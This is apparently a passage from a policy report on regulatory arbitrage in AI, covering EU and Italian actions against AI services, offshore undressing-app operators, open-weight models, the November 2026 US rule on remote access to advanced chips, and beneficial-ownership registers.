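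Meta tried something closer to arbitrage with its open-weight Llama models. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, withheld the rights to those models from people living in the EU and companies based there, but let Europeans use products that other companies had built with them. An American firm could thus build one of these models into an app and sell it in Paris, although Meta had formally kept the models out of the EU.

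The Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover this arrangement. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution, the company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. A company is therefore still responsible for the model, although it may know little about how Meta trained it.

### Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban

Customers can't easily leave a strict market, but they can disguise their location. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. Two economists used the sudden block to study how people respond to losing access to an AI service.

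Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Google's index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points in Italy on the first working day. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week.

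The evidence for a fall in output was weaker than it looked, because releases are rare and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied over 36,000 users and added Spain as a comparison. It compared four working days before the ban with four after it and found no significant effect on output overall, though Italians closed fewer reported software issues. In the first two working days after the ban, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, and their suggested code was accepted more often. The effect then shrank. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing beginners down, but they cannot rule out that ChatGPT was simply distracting them.

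Both versions find the jump in attempts at evasion, but neither has data on how many people reached ChatGPT through a VPN. Many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, and programmers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot. The ban was therefore a mild test, and it applied to an early, much weaker ChatGPT. A similar ban in 2026 would interrupt far more work, and users would have more reason to get round it.

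The authority still got much of what it wanted, because OpenAI addressed the privacy concerns and the service returned in late April. Users who evaded the block did not help OpenAI much, since a company cannot build a business in Italy on customers who have to hide their location.

### Companies that regulators cannot reach

Rules that depend on access to a market are weak against a company that does not need that market. Clearview AI, an American firm, collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service for police. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it a total of more than €95 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview told the Dutch authority that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. Because Clearview used photographs of Europeans without relying on European customers,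 the authorities could not put pressure on it by threatening its sales.

"Undressing" services, which generate a fake naked image from a photograph of a clothed person, do have customers in strict countries, and their operators hide instead. In 2023 boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used ClothOff to make such images of more than 20 girls from local schools. The city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024, saying that people had visited them 200 million times in six months. The results of this and other cases depended heavily on where the operator was.

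| Operator | Registered in | Action | Result by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briver | United States | San Francisco lawsuit | Settled in 2025; $100,000 penalty and a ban on running such sites |
| Itai Tech | United Kingdom | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, fined it £50,000 for lacking age checks | Blocked British users |
| Joy Timeline | Hong Kong | Meta sued over advertisements for its CrushAI apps | Case filed in Hong Kong in June 2025 |
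| AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 (ClothOff) | British Virgin Islands | Italian order to stop processing Italians' data; lawsuit by a New Jersey teenager | Still available on the web |

Authorities had the most success against operators registered in their own country. Even then the sums were small, and Itai Tech may have lost little by blocking Britain. San Francisco's lawsuit also led several other sites to close or block Californians. This helps potential victims in California, but a site that blocks one state can still serve users everywhere else.

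ClothOff was much harder to reach. In 2024 *The Guardian* traced some of its payments to a London company that appeared to be a front, and found links between the service and people in Belarus. The New Jersey plaintiff, whose classmates had allegedly used ClothOff on photographs taken when she was 14, sued the British Virgin Islands company in October 2025. Her lawyers also believe ClothOff's operators are in Belarus, which makes it difficult even to deliver the court papers. They face the same problem as the tax investigator looking for the French builder, but Belarus has even less reason to help an American court than Jersey has to help a French one.

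Almost every factor in the decision rule for moving favours relocating such a service. It needs few staff, no chips of its own and no investors who care about its reputation. San Francisco's complaint describes sites built on adapted versions of open-source image models. If an authority blocks one web address, the operator can register another within hours.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the AI Act's new prohibitions cover systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Act applies to ClothOff if it serves Europeans, wherever its company is registered. But the Act's highest fines will not deter owners whom nobody can identify or bring to court. The ban should work better against ordinary app makers, and it gives authorities a clearer reason to demand that other companies stop doing business with services like ClothOff.

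Those other companies are often easy to find. The publication Indicator examined 85 undressing sites in 2025 and found that 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivering their pages. It estimated the sites could be earning up to $36 million a year. Regulators may be unable to act against an operator in Belarus, but the operator still needs other companies to deliver its site and process its customers' payments.

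### Models that cross borders as files

A regulator may have no service to block if the model is open-weight. A company in Milan can run a model from Hangzhou on its own computers without the developer signing a contract, processing a payment or knowing that the company exists.

In January 2025 the Italian authority that had restricted ChatGPT asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that let anyone use and modify them, so an Italian firm could run R1 itself or buy access from an American cloud company. This did not undermine the order's purpose, which was to keep personal data away from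 DeepSeek, because a firm running its own copy sends DeepSeek nothing. But the availability of the weights would have defeated a rule meant to keep a dangerous capability out of Italy.

Recalling a model would be equally difficult. The Commission could order a developer to take down the weights, and a large hosting site would probably cooperate, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies. They could retrain the model to remove its safeguards and publish the altered version from another country. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many duties unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. The Act also applies to businesses in the EU that use AI, so once the high-risk rules apply, the Milanese company would be responsible for how it used the model in hiring, for example.

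American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models mainly because they are cheap and good, not to escape regulation. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that 20–30% of the start-ups pitching to the firm used open models and that about 80% of those used Chinese ones, which would be 16–24% of all the start-ups. This is one investor's impression. Large companies were using Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American models at 15.8%.

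A model from a country with different rules can spread through the American economy without its developer opening an office there. California could require an American developer to publish a safety framework, but would find it much harder to compel a Chinese developer that earned nothing from Californians. China and the United States have also left this route largely open, since China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public and the United States no longer has an export-control category for model weights.

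Regulators can still act against the businesses that run these models. The largest models need servers with several advanced chips, so most users rent access from a cloud company, which regulators can locate and which has other business at risk. But smaller models run on laptops, and authorities cannot monitor them all. Giving weights away is also an expensive way for a frontier developer to avoid rules, because it needs revenue from customers to pay for its next training run. Once it starts charging customers in Paris or San Francisco, regulators there can again threaten its revenue.

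## Export controls on chips and rented computing

Regulators can block chip exports, even though they cannot recall model weights that people have already copied. The largest models need many advanced chips, so a government that controls the chip supply has some control over who can train and run those models. The United States has used this power against China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended its controls to chips in other countries that Chinese customers use remotely.

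### Why chips are easier to control than money

Advanced AI chips come from a small group of firms. Nvidia designs most of the chips that American rules cover, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all the leading designs. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies supply almost all the fast memory that the chips need. A developer that these firms refuse to supply has few alternatives. In offshore finance, by contrast, a bank can create a deposit in Jersey by changing a database entry, and thousands of agents sell the companies that own such deposits, so clients of Mossack Fonseca could go to another agent.

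Governments can also count chips. Each chip model has a known speed, so a seller can add up how much computing power it has delivered to a customer. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a data centre has to keep buying them. The threat of refusing future sales therefore puts pressure even on an operator that already has plenty.

The largest sites are also easy to spot, but smaller ones are not. Several hundred chips fit in an ordinary building and need only about a megawatt of power, roughly as much as 800 American homes.

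There are so few suppliers that a private company can set terms for a whole industry, which no company agent in Panama could have done in the offshore industry. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was imposing a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners shortly before the new rule.

### How American law follows a chip abroad

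An American chip stays under American export law wherever it goes, unlike a ship, which gets a new nationality when its owner registers it in Liberia. Sending the chip from Singapore to China is a "re-export" and needs the same licence as a shipment from California. Handing it to someone else in Singapore, or putting it to a different use there, can be an "in-country transfer".

The law also covers many products that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad comes under American controls if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory with certain American equipment. If Nvidia designs a chip in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese firm puts it in a server for a buyer in Thailand, American law applies to the sale because of how the chip was designed and made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced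 Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further rules of this kind, mainly for chipmaking equipment.

Chinese companies could not get round these controls simply by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in Malaysia. This requirement remained in force when the government stopped enforcing other chip rules in 2025, although some exporters may have thought it had lapsed. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed the requirement still applied.

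Chinese companies could still rent computing power. In January 2009 the bureau had advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau's written opinions, which told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, help to explain why Morrison Foerster finds its new assertions about earlier rentals contestable.

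### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the text of the new rule. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule took effect before the public could comment, which the government justified under a 2018 export-control law. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

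Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

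The text of the rule requires a licence for the chip, depending on whom the chip will serve. Some summaries instead describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which reports the findings of a chip research firm. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a developer in Shanghai, the change of use can itself require a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. Putting the chip into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement. Export law normally ignores small amounts of American content in foreign products, but the bureau makes no such exception here.

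Data centres that already served these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions". This threat works only because operators will need to buy more chips.

The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media service shows its users. The bureau exempted them because it considers them less of a security threat. But companies can run recommenders and train language models on the same chips, so the exemption depends on what a customer does with the chips after logging in, which a data centre may find hard to check.

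Another provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that monthly reports must cover the exempt companies' shipments. The exemption lets an American cloud company bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, but the American company would still need the data-centre licence if it rented enough of them to Chinese customers.

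The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to order advanced chips from foreign factories. Without this change, a Chinese company that could not rent Nvidia's chips might have had its own design made abroad.

### How many chips the threshold allows

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The bureau calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 of these chips exceed the threshold.

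| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Servers of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 (2022–24) | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 (2024–25) | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

If the 2,000 chips that the Shanghai developer rented near Kuala Lumpur were H200s, they would total nearly 32 million units, well above the threshold. A university group renting a few dozen H200s would be far below it. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was more than 2,000 times that of the 758 chips, so the bureau has set the limit far below what a frontier developer needs.

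An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance their work and copy data as a single system. A company that rents Chinese customers 500 H200s in Johor and another 500 at a linked site in Batam provides about 15.8 million units and needs a licence, although neither site would need one alone. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they sell to these customers from the rest. The firm also expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power across sites to be important topics in the public comments.

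Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed licence applications to sell some advanced chips directly to China case by case, and may approve them, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the limit as a total processing performance (TPP) of less than 21,000 per chip, which allows the H200 but not the B200. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe how the buyer checks its own customers and list any intended remote users from countries such as China, Iran and Russia. The computing power they export also cannot exceed half of what they ship to American customers.

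This makes American policy look inconsistent. The government had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China by the time it restricted the rental of 758 elsewhere. One defence is that officials learn through licensing who is getting the chips and on what terms, which they don't learn from an unlicensed rental. But that would justify supervising Chinese access, and the bureau's stated aim is to "undermine" that access.

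### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader system that the Biden administration published in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with the easiest terms for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could import. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes some of the exceptions, which would have allowed small amounts of computing power to go to most countries and approved companies to build data centres abroad without a separate authorisation each time. Companies from the United States and certain allies could get approval to build almost anywhere, while others could get it only for specified locations.

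After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The replacement rule is narrower. A data centre in Norway or the United Arab Emirates does not need the new licence for countries with a high risk of diversion, but the worldwide data-centre control still covers it if it serves Chinese customers on a large scale. The US foreign direct product rule for advanced chips also still applies worldwide.

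The Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the weights of private models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not those of open-weight models. Since its repeal, a company may need a licence to send 758 chips to a data centre that serves a Chinese developer, but there is no corresponding category for exporting a finished model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. The controls therefore restrict the training of powerful models more than their possession.

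The repeal also makes it easier for an American developer to gradually move its computing abroad. The new rule gives American-owned companies favourable terms in the five listed countries and, unlike the old one, sets no general limit on building outside the United States.

### Checking where a chip is

Export officials rarely see a chip again after it leaves the country. Location verification would let them check its location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered and measures how long the reply took.

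Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but nothing can make it appear nearer as long as its key stays secret. Replies to several servers narrow down the area where the chip could be.

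The method could have exposed the alleged fraud in the Super Micro case, because non-working copies of servers cannot sign anything. If a chip stops responding, officials know to investigate, but they do not know where it has gone. Location verification would not have revealed the Shanghai developer's rental, because the chips near Kuala Lumpur were where their owner had said they would be. To enforce a rule about remote customers, officials also need to know who is using the chips.

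Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that a chip had gone somewhere other than its intended destination. None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule imposes such a duty.

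Nvidia had built optional location software by December 2025, which suggests that location checks are practical for its newer chips. Requiring them could still reduce its sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited the American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A location check does not need to give anyone control over the chip, but a foreign buyer has to trust the manufacturer not to have built in such control.

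### What a supplier has to know

The data-centre licence depends on the supplier's "knowledge", which American export regulations define broadly to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer knowledge from evidence that a supplier consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. In the terms used for offshore professionals, the definition covers complicit and wilfully blind suppliers, but not those that make proper checks and are deceived.

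Suppose a new company in Singapore with a nominee director wants to rent 1,000 H200s in Malaysia. If the data centre's staff see that all the engineers work in Shanghai and a Chinese developer pays the bills, they cannot point to the Singaporean name on the contract and claim ignorance. If the customer supplies convincing false records, the data centre may have broken no rule even though a Chinese developer uses the chips. The bureau expects suppliers and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership, but how well they do so depends on what they can find out about a customer's owners.

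Suppliers have already begun to pass the risk on to their customers. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Such a warning can make a cloud company more careful, but it can also lead the company to refuse anyone with a Chinese connection, including customers the rule allows.

### Staff, money and political will

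The Bureau of Industry and Security is small for its workload. Its 2025 budget was about $191 million, less than the value of the servers in the Los Angeles smuggling case. That year CNAS pointed out that a single American export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. The new rule increases the bureau's workload by adding licence applications from five countries, monthly reports on American-owned companies and the customers of data centres throughout the world.

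Past evasion may have been much greater than prosecutions suggest. SemiAnalysis, the research firm cited by AIAIAI.FYI, says its data show that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is probably around a million chips, and not far below OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. This figure is hard to reconcile with the CNAS median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, even allowing for other years. Both estimates are uncertain because the people involved try to hide the trade, but if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, the earlier controls failed on a large scale.

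Enforcement also depends on what the president wants. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, links the rule to pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that it had knowingly ignored smuggling. The government issued the rule as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau had not written. A rule the White House imposed this quickly could also become a concession in trade talks.

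There are some signs that the controls affect supply. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million just before the rule. Buyers would not pay such prices if they could easily get the chips elsewhere. But these prices also let smugglers earn more from each successful shipment.

### What host countries stand to lose

The rule imposes large costs on countries that did not write it. Within ten days, server makers including Dell and Super Micro had reportedly been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Some of the delayed business may return once suppliers have licences.

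Singapore responded cautiously. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that its ministries said they were talking to American officials about "trusted access for Singapore companies". They also said Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws, including export controls. This is consistent with its response to China over Manus.

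Washington has given other governments reasons to respond similarly. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under American export rules. But these governments also have a grievance, because the exemption for American-owned companies puts local cloud companies at a disadvantage in their home markets.

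Some countries may therefore look for chips elsewhere. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 AI chips from Huawei, but withdrew the remarks a day later. Malaysia evidently did not want a confrontation with Washington at that point. It might decide differently if American chips were scarce and Huawei had plenty to sell.

### Other chips and better software

Chinese chips weaken the controls most inside China, where American officials cannot inspect a factory or seize a server. The United States claims authority over Huawei's AI chips because their production probably involved American technology, and in 2025 it warned companies that using them could break export law. Chinese developers can ignore that warning, although a bank with business in New York has to take it seriously. For now, China's limited chip production does more than the warning to protect the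 controls.

Improvements in software also weaken the threshold, though more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, after two years the same 757 H200s could do what had previously required about 6,000. A threshold that stayed at 12 million units would therefore allow unlicensed customers to train increasingly capable models.

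DeepSeek's V3, a leading open-weight model when it appeared in December 2024, shows how much is already possible below the threshold. The company reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly. With 757 H100s, the same number of chip-hours would take about five months. The comparison leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and by late 2026 V3 was far behind the frontier. In 2026, researchers also examined whether training spread over many sites weakens rules of this kind.

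Better software also helps companies with more chips, so export controls can still keep Chinese developers behind American ones, but the controls cannot permanently keep a particular capability out of anyone's reach. This limit matters less in a contest between countries, where the size of the lead is what counts, than it would for a rule meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing anywhere.

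### Using the controls for safety rules

The American controls restrict rivals' access to computing power, but they do not require anyone to test a model, protect its weights or report an accident. Whether a developer needs a licence depends on whether it is Chinese or American, not on its safety record. Governments could use the same points of control to enforce safety rules, but they would have to change several things.

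To improve safety, the rules would have to depend on what a company does rather than where its parent is based. Exempting American companies makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but it would exempt most of the developers capable of building the most powerful models. A licence could bar a data centre from renting large amounts of computing power to developers that don't meet certain safety standards, whatever their nationality.

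The threshold would probably have to rise as well. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If each H200 sustained 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of its maximum speed at 16-bit precision, the 757 chips at the export threshold would need more than ten years to train such a model. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, or 42 times the threshold. A safety rule aimed at such training runs could therefore exempt most customers, although the government would have to lower the threshold as software improved.

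Export law alone would not be enough, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and a developer that trains a model in Texas on chips already there exports nothing. A safety rule would therefore depend mainly on domestic law. Export controls would be most useful against a developer that tried to escape that law by training abroad. Non-American operators in third countries have little compute, and much of it consists of chips that American law still covers. A developer that moved from California to Abu Dhabi might escape all its duties under Californian law but still be bound by the same safety conditions in the licence for its chips.

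Officials would also need to know what the chips were doing. A location check cannot show whether they are being used for a dangerous training run or a weather forecast. The exemption for recommender systems already raises a simpler version of this problem. Inspectors would need records from the data centre and probably access to the finished model.

Most other governments could not use these controls without American help. The Netherlands can stop ASML from selling a machine, but it has no similar power over an Nvidia chip that is already in Malaysia. The United States could make strict safety rules very hard to escape by moving abroad, but if it preferred weak rules, a government that wanted stricter ones would have to rely mainly on its own market and any data centres it had at home.

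## Ownership disclosure and legal duties on intermediaries

A data centre in Malaysia can turn away a Chinese developer only if it knows that the developer controls the Singaporean company signing the contract. Tax authorities have had the same problem with offshore wealth for decades. Governments have responded by requiring companies to name their owners in a register, and by requiring banks, lawyers and other intermediaries to check their clients or holding them partly responsible for what their clients do.

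### How an ownership register works

A beneficial-ownership register is an official list of the people who own or control companies. Nearly 100 countries had set one up by February 2025, according to *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025), a study of Britain's Register of Overseas Entities. That register covers foreign companies that own land or buildings in the United Kingdom. Each company must name anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, or who has significant influence or control over it in some other way. The company files the information, a regulated firm verifies the identities of the people named, and anyone can search the register. Companies must also update their entries every year, according to *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026) by Companies House, the agency that runs the register.

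Each of these steps can fail. If five cousins each own 20% of a company, none passes the 25% threshold. A cousin who directs the other four should register as having control, but nobody can see that from the shareholdings. The company may also name a nominee, and the firm that verifies identities can confirm that the nominee exists and holds a valid passport without learning whose money it is.

Trusts cause the most trouble for ownership disclosure. Suppose the French builder's British Virgin Islands company buys a flat in London. A Jersey trustee owns the company's shares, so the company names the trustee as its owner, and a French tax inspector who searches the public register finds the trustee's name. Companies House also collects details of the trust. At first it passed them only to HMRC, but since 2025 members of the public have been able to apply for them.

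### What Britain's register changed

The British government announced the register in February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and opened it that August. Collin and colleagues compared property purchases by companies from tax havens with those by other foreign companies, before and after the announcement. If buyers used havens for secrecy, purchases by haven companies should have fallen more than purchases by other foreign companies.

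The chance that companies from a given haven would buy any property in a given month fell by 5.7 percentage points relative to companies from elsewhere. Companies from the average haven bought 3.6 fewer properties a month, worth about £4.8 million. Across 53 havens, that comes to roughly £5.6 billion by the end of 2023, but the figure drops to £550 million if Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands are excluded.

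Western governments imposed sanctions on Russians in the same weeks, which could explain the fall. To test this, the researchers removed havens from the data one at a time, starting with the most popular among Russian owners. On most measures they could remove between 10 and 13 before the effect lost statistical significance, so Russian buyers were probably not the main cause. It is harder to rule out that buyers switched to companies in the comparison group. The study measures the gap between that group's purchases and haven purchases. If a buyer replaces a Jersey company with a Dutch one, haven purchases fall and the comparison group's rise, so the gap widens although total investment is the same.

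Most existing owners kept their properties. The number of properties held through havens fell from about 179,000 to 173,000, and the researchers found no wave of sales, no effect on house prices, and no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies. The register therefore seems to have deterred some new buyers without exposing or driving out many existing owners.

### Who is still hidden

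LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023) reports an early count in which even law enforcement agencies did not know the owners of 35% of 152,000 properties. For 10% of the properties, the overseas company holding the property was missing from the register, and for another 25% it had left out essential information.

In January 2026, Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026) examined nearly 100,000 properties in England and Wales that offshore companies own. The think tank's order-of-magnitude estimate of their value is about £460 billion. It could not find the human owner in 44% of cases.

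| What the register shows | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A real owner | 56% |
| Only a trustee | 21% |
| A claim that there is no beneficial owner | 10% |
| Nothing, because the company never registered | 8% |
| Only another foreign company | 5% |

Some of these entries are lawful, since a building owned by several pension funds may have no owner with a stake above 25%. A single case can also distort a country's figures. One Singaporean company, whose directors went to prison for fraud, accounts for more than 1,000 of Singapore's 1,425 unregistered properties.

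Professional trustees are harder to excuse. Of 201 in the data, 181 had never disclosed a true owner for any property. Tax Policy Associates argues that this is usually unlawful, because the person who put the property into the trust normally writes the trustee a "letter of wishes", which the trustee follows in practice. Trustees could answer that these letters do not legally bind them, but that answer is less persuasive if they usually follow the letters anyway.

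Collin and colleagues found the same weakness by a different method. When they removed likely nominees, the share of companies in havens that named a person as owner fell from 73% to 42%, while the share elsewhere barely changed from 66%. They counted everyone with an address in a haven as a nominee, which misclassifies owners who really live in places like Jersey, but the drop is too large for this to explain much of it.

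The registration requirement works well for new purchases. Companies failed to register for 9% of the properties they acquired before 2023, but for only 1% of those they acquired in 2025. A company cannot obtain legal title to a new property without registering, and the buyer's lawyer and lender both have reason to insist that it does. But over the same period, the share of companies claiming to have no beneficial owner rose from 9% to 19%. Companies evidently learned that they had to file, but that hardly anyone would check their filings.

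### The American property programme

The United States first tried a narrower disclosure rule. From 2016, the Treasury required companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage to report their owners. The rule initially applied in Manhattan and Miami and later covered 22 counties, according to Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program on stemming the tide*. Szakonyi and Hollenbach's *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of US property* describes a study of millions of sales between 2014 and 2019, which compared counties as they joined the programme with counties outside it. The study found no overall effect on cash purchases by companies and little sign that buyers had switched to other kinds of purchase.

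The researchers blame weak enforcement, since the Treasury did little to check the reports. In their later British study, they add that the American reports were secret, whereas journalists could search the British register and write about what they found. They concede that they cannot test this explanation directly. The British law also covered properties at every price and withheld legal title from companies that ignored it, and either difference could matter as much as publicity.

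Disclosure can also push people from one kind of entity to another. When Britain required Scottish limited partnerships, a favourite of money launderers, to name their owners, new registrations fell by more than 70%, according to Brookings. The people who would have registered them may have set up another kind of entity instead.

### Courts and governments pull back

In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that opening ownership registers to everyone interfered too much with privacy. Brookings' *The UK's landmark effort to stop dirty money* reports that several countries, including Cyprus, quickly closed public access. The privacy concern is real, because a kidnapper or an abusive former spouse could use a register to find out what someone owns, and most of the people listed have done nothing wrong. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to give access by July 2026 to people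 with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups. This protects privacy, but an investigator who has to apply for records is less likely to stumble on something unexpected.

From January 2024, the U.S. Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners confidentially to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. FinCEN exempted domestic companies in March 2025. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what Americans had already filed, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Treasury calls the reporting duty a burden on millions of law-abiding owners. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

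A group of states has sued to overturn the exemption and stop FinCEN from deleting records. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the lawsuit does not change anyone's duties for now and that FinCEN may already have begun the deletion.

FinCEN had also turned its property programme into a nationwide rule, with compliance estimated to cost about $500 million. Dinsmore's *Texas Federal Court Vacates Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule* explains that a judge struck it down on 19 March 2026, ruling that the law allows FinCEN to demand reports only of "suspicious" transactions. The government appealed in May, according to Adams and Reese's *Notice of Appeal Filed Following Vacatur of FinCEN Residential Real Estate Transfers* (2026).

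For AI, the exemption of domestic companies matters most. A Chinese developer can own a Delaware company that buys or rents advanced chips, and the company has no duty to tell the federal government who owns it. CBS News found Chinese-owned companies in the United States doing something very similar. A supplier that wants to know the owner must rely on what the customer chooses to disclose.

### The 50 per cent rule

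The US government's Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that exporters may not supply with certain goods without a licence. For years, a listing did not automatically cover subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new firm under another name and keep buying through it until officials noticed and listed that firm too.

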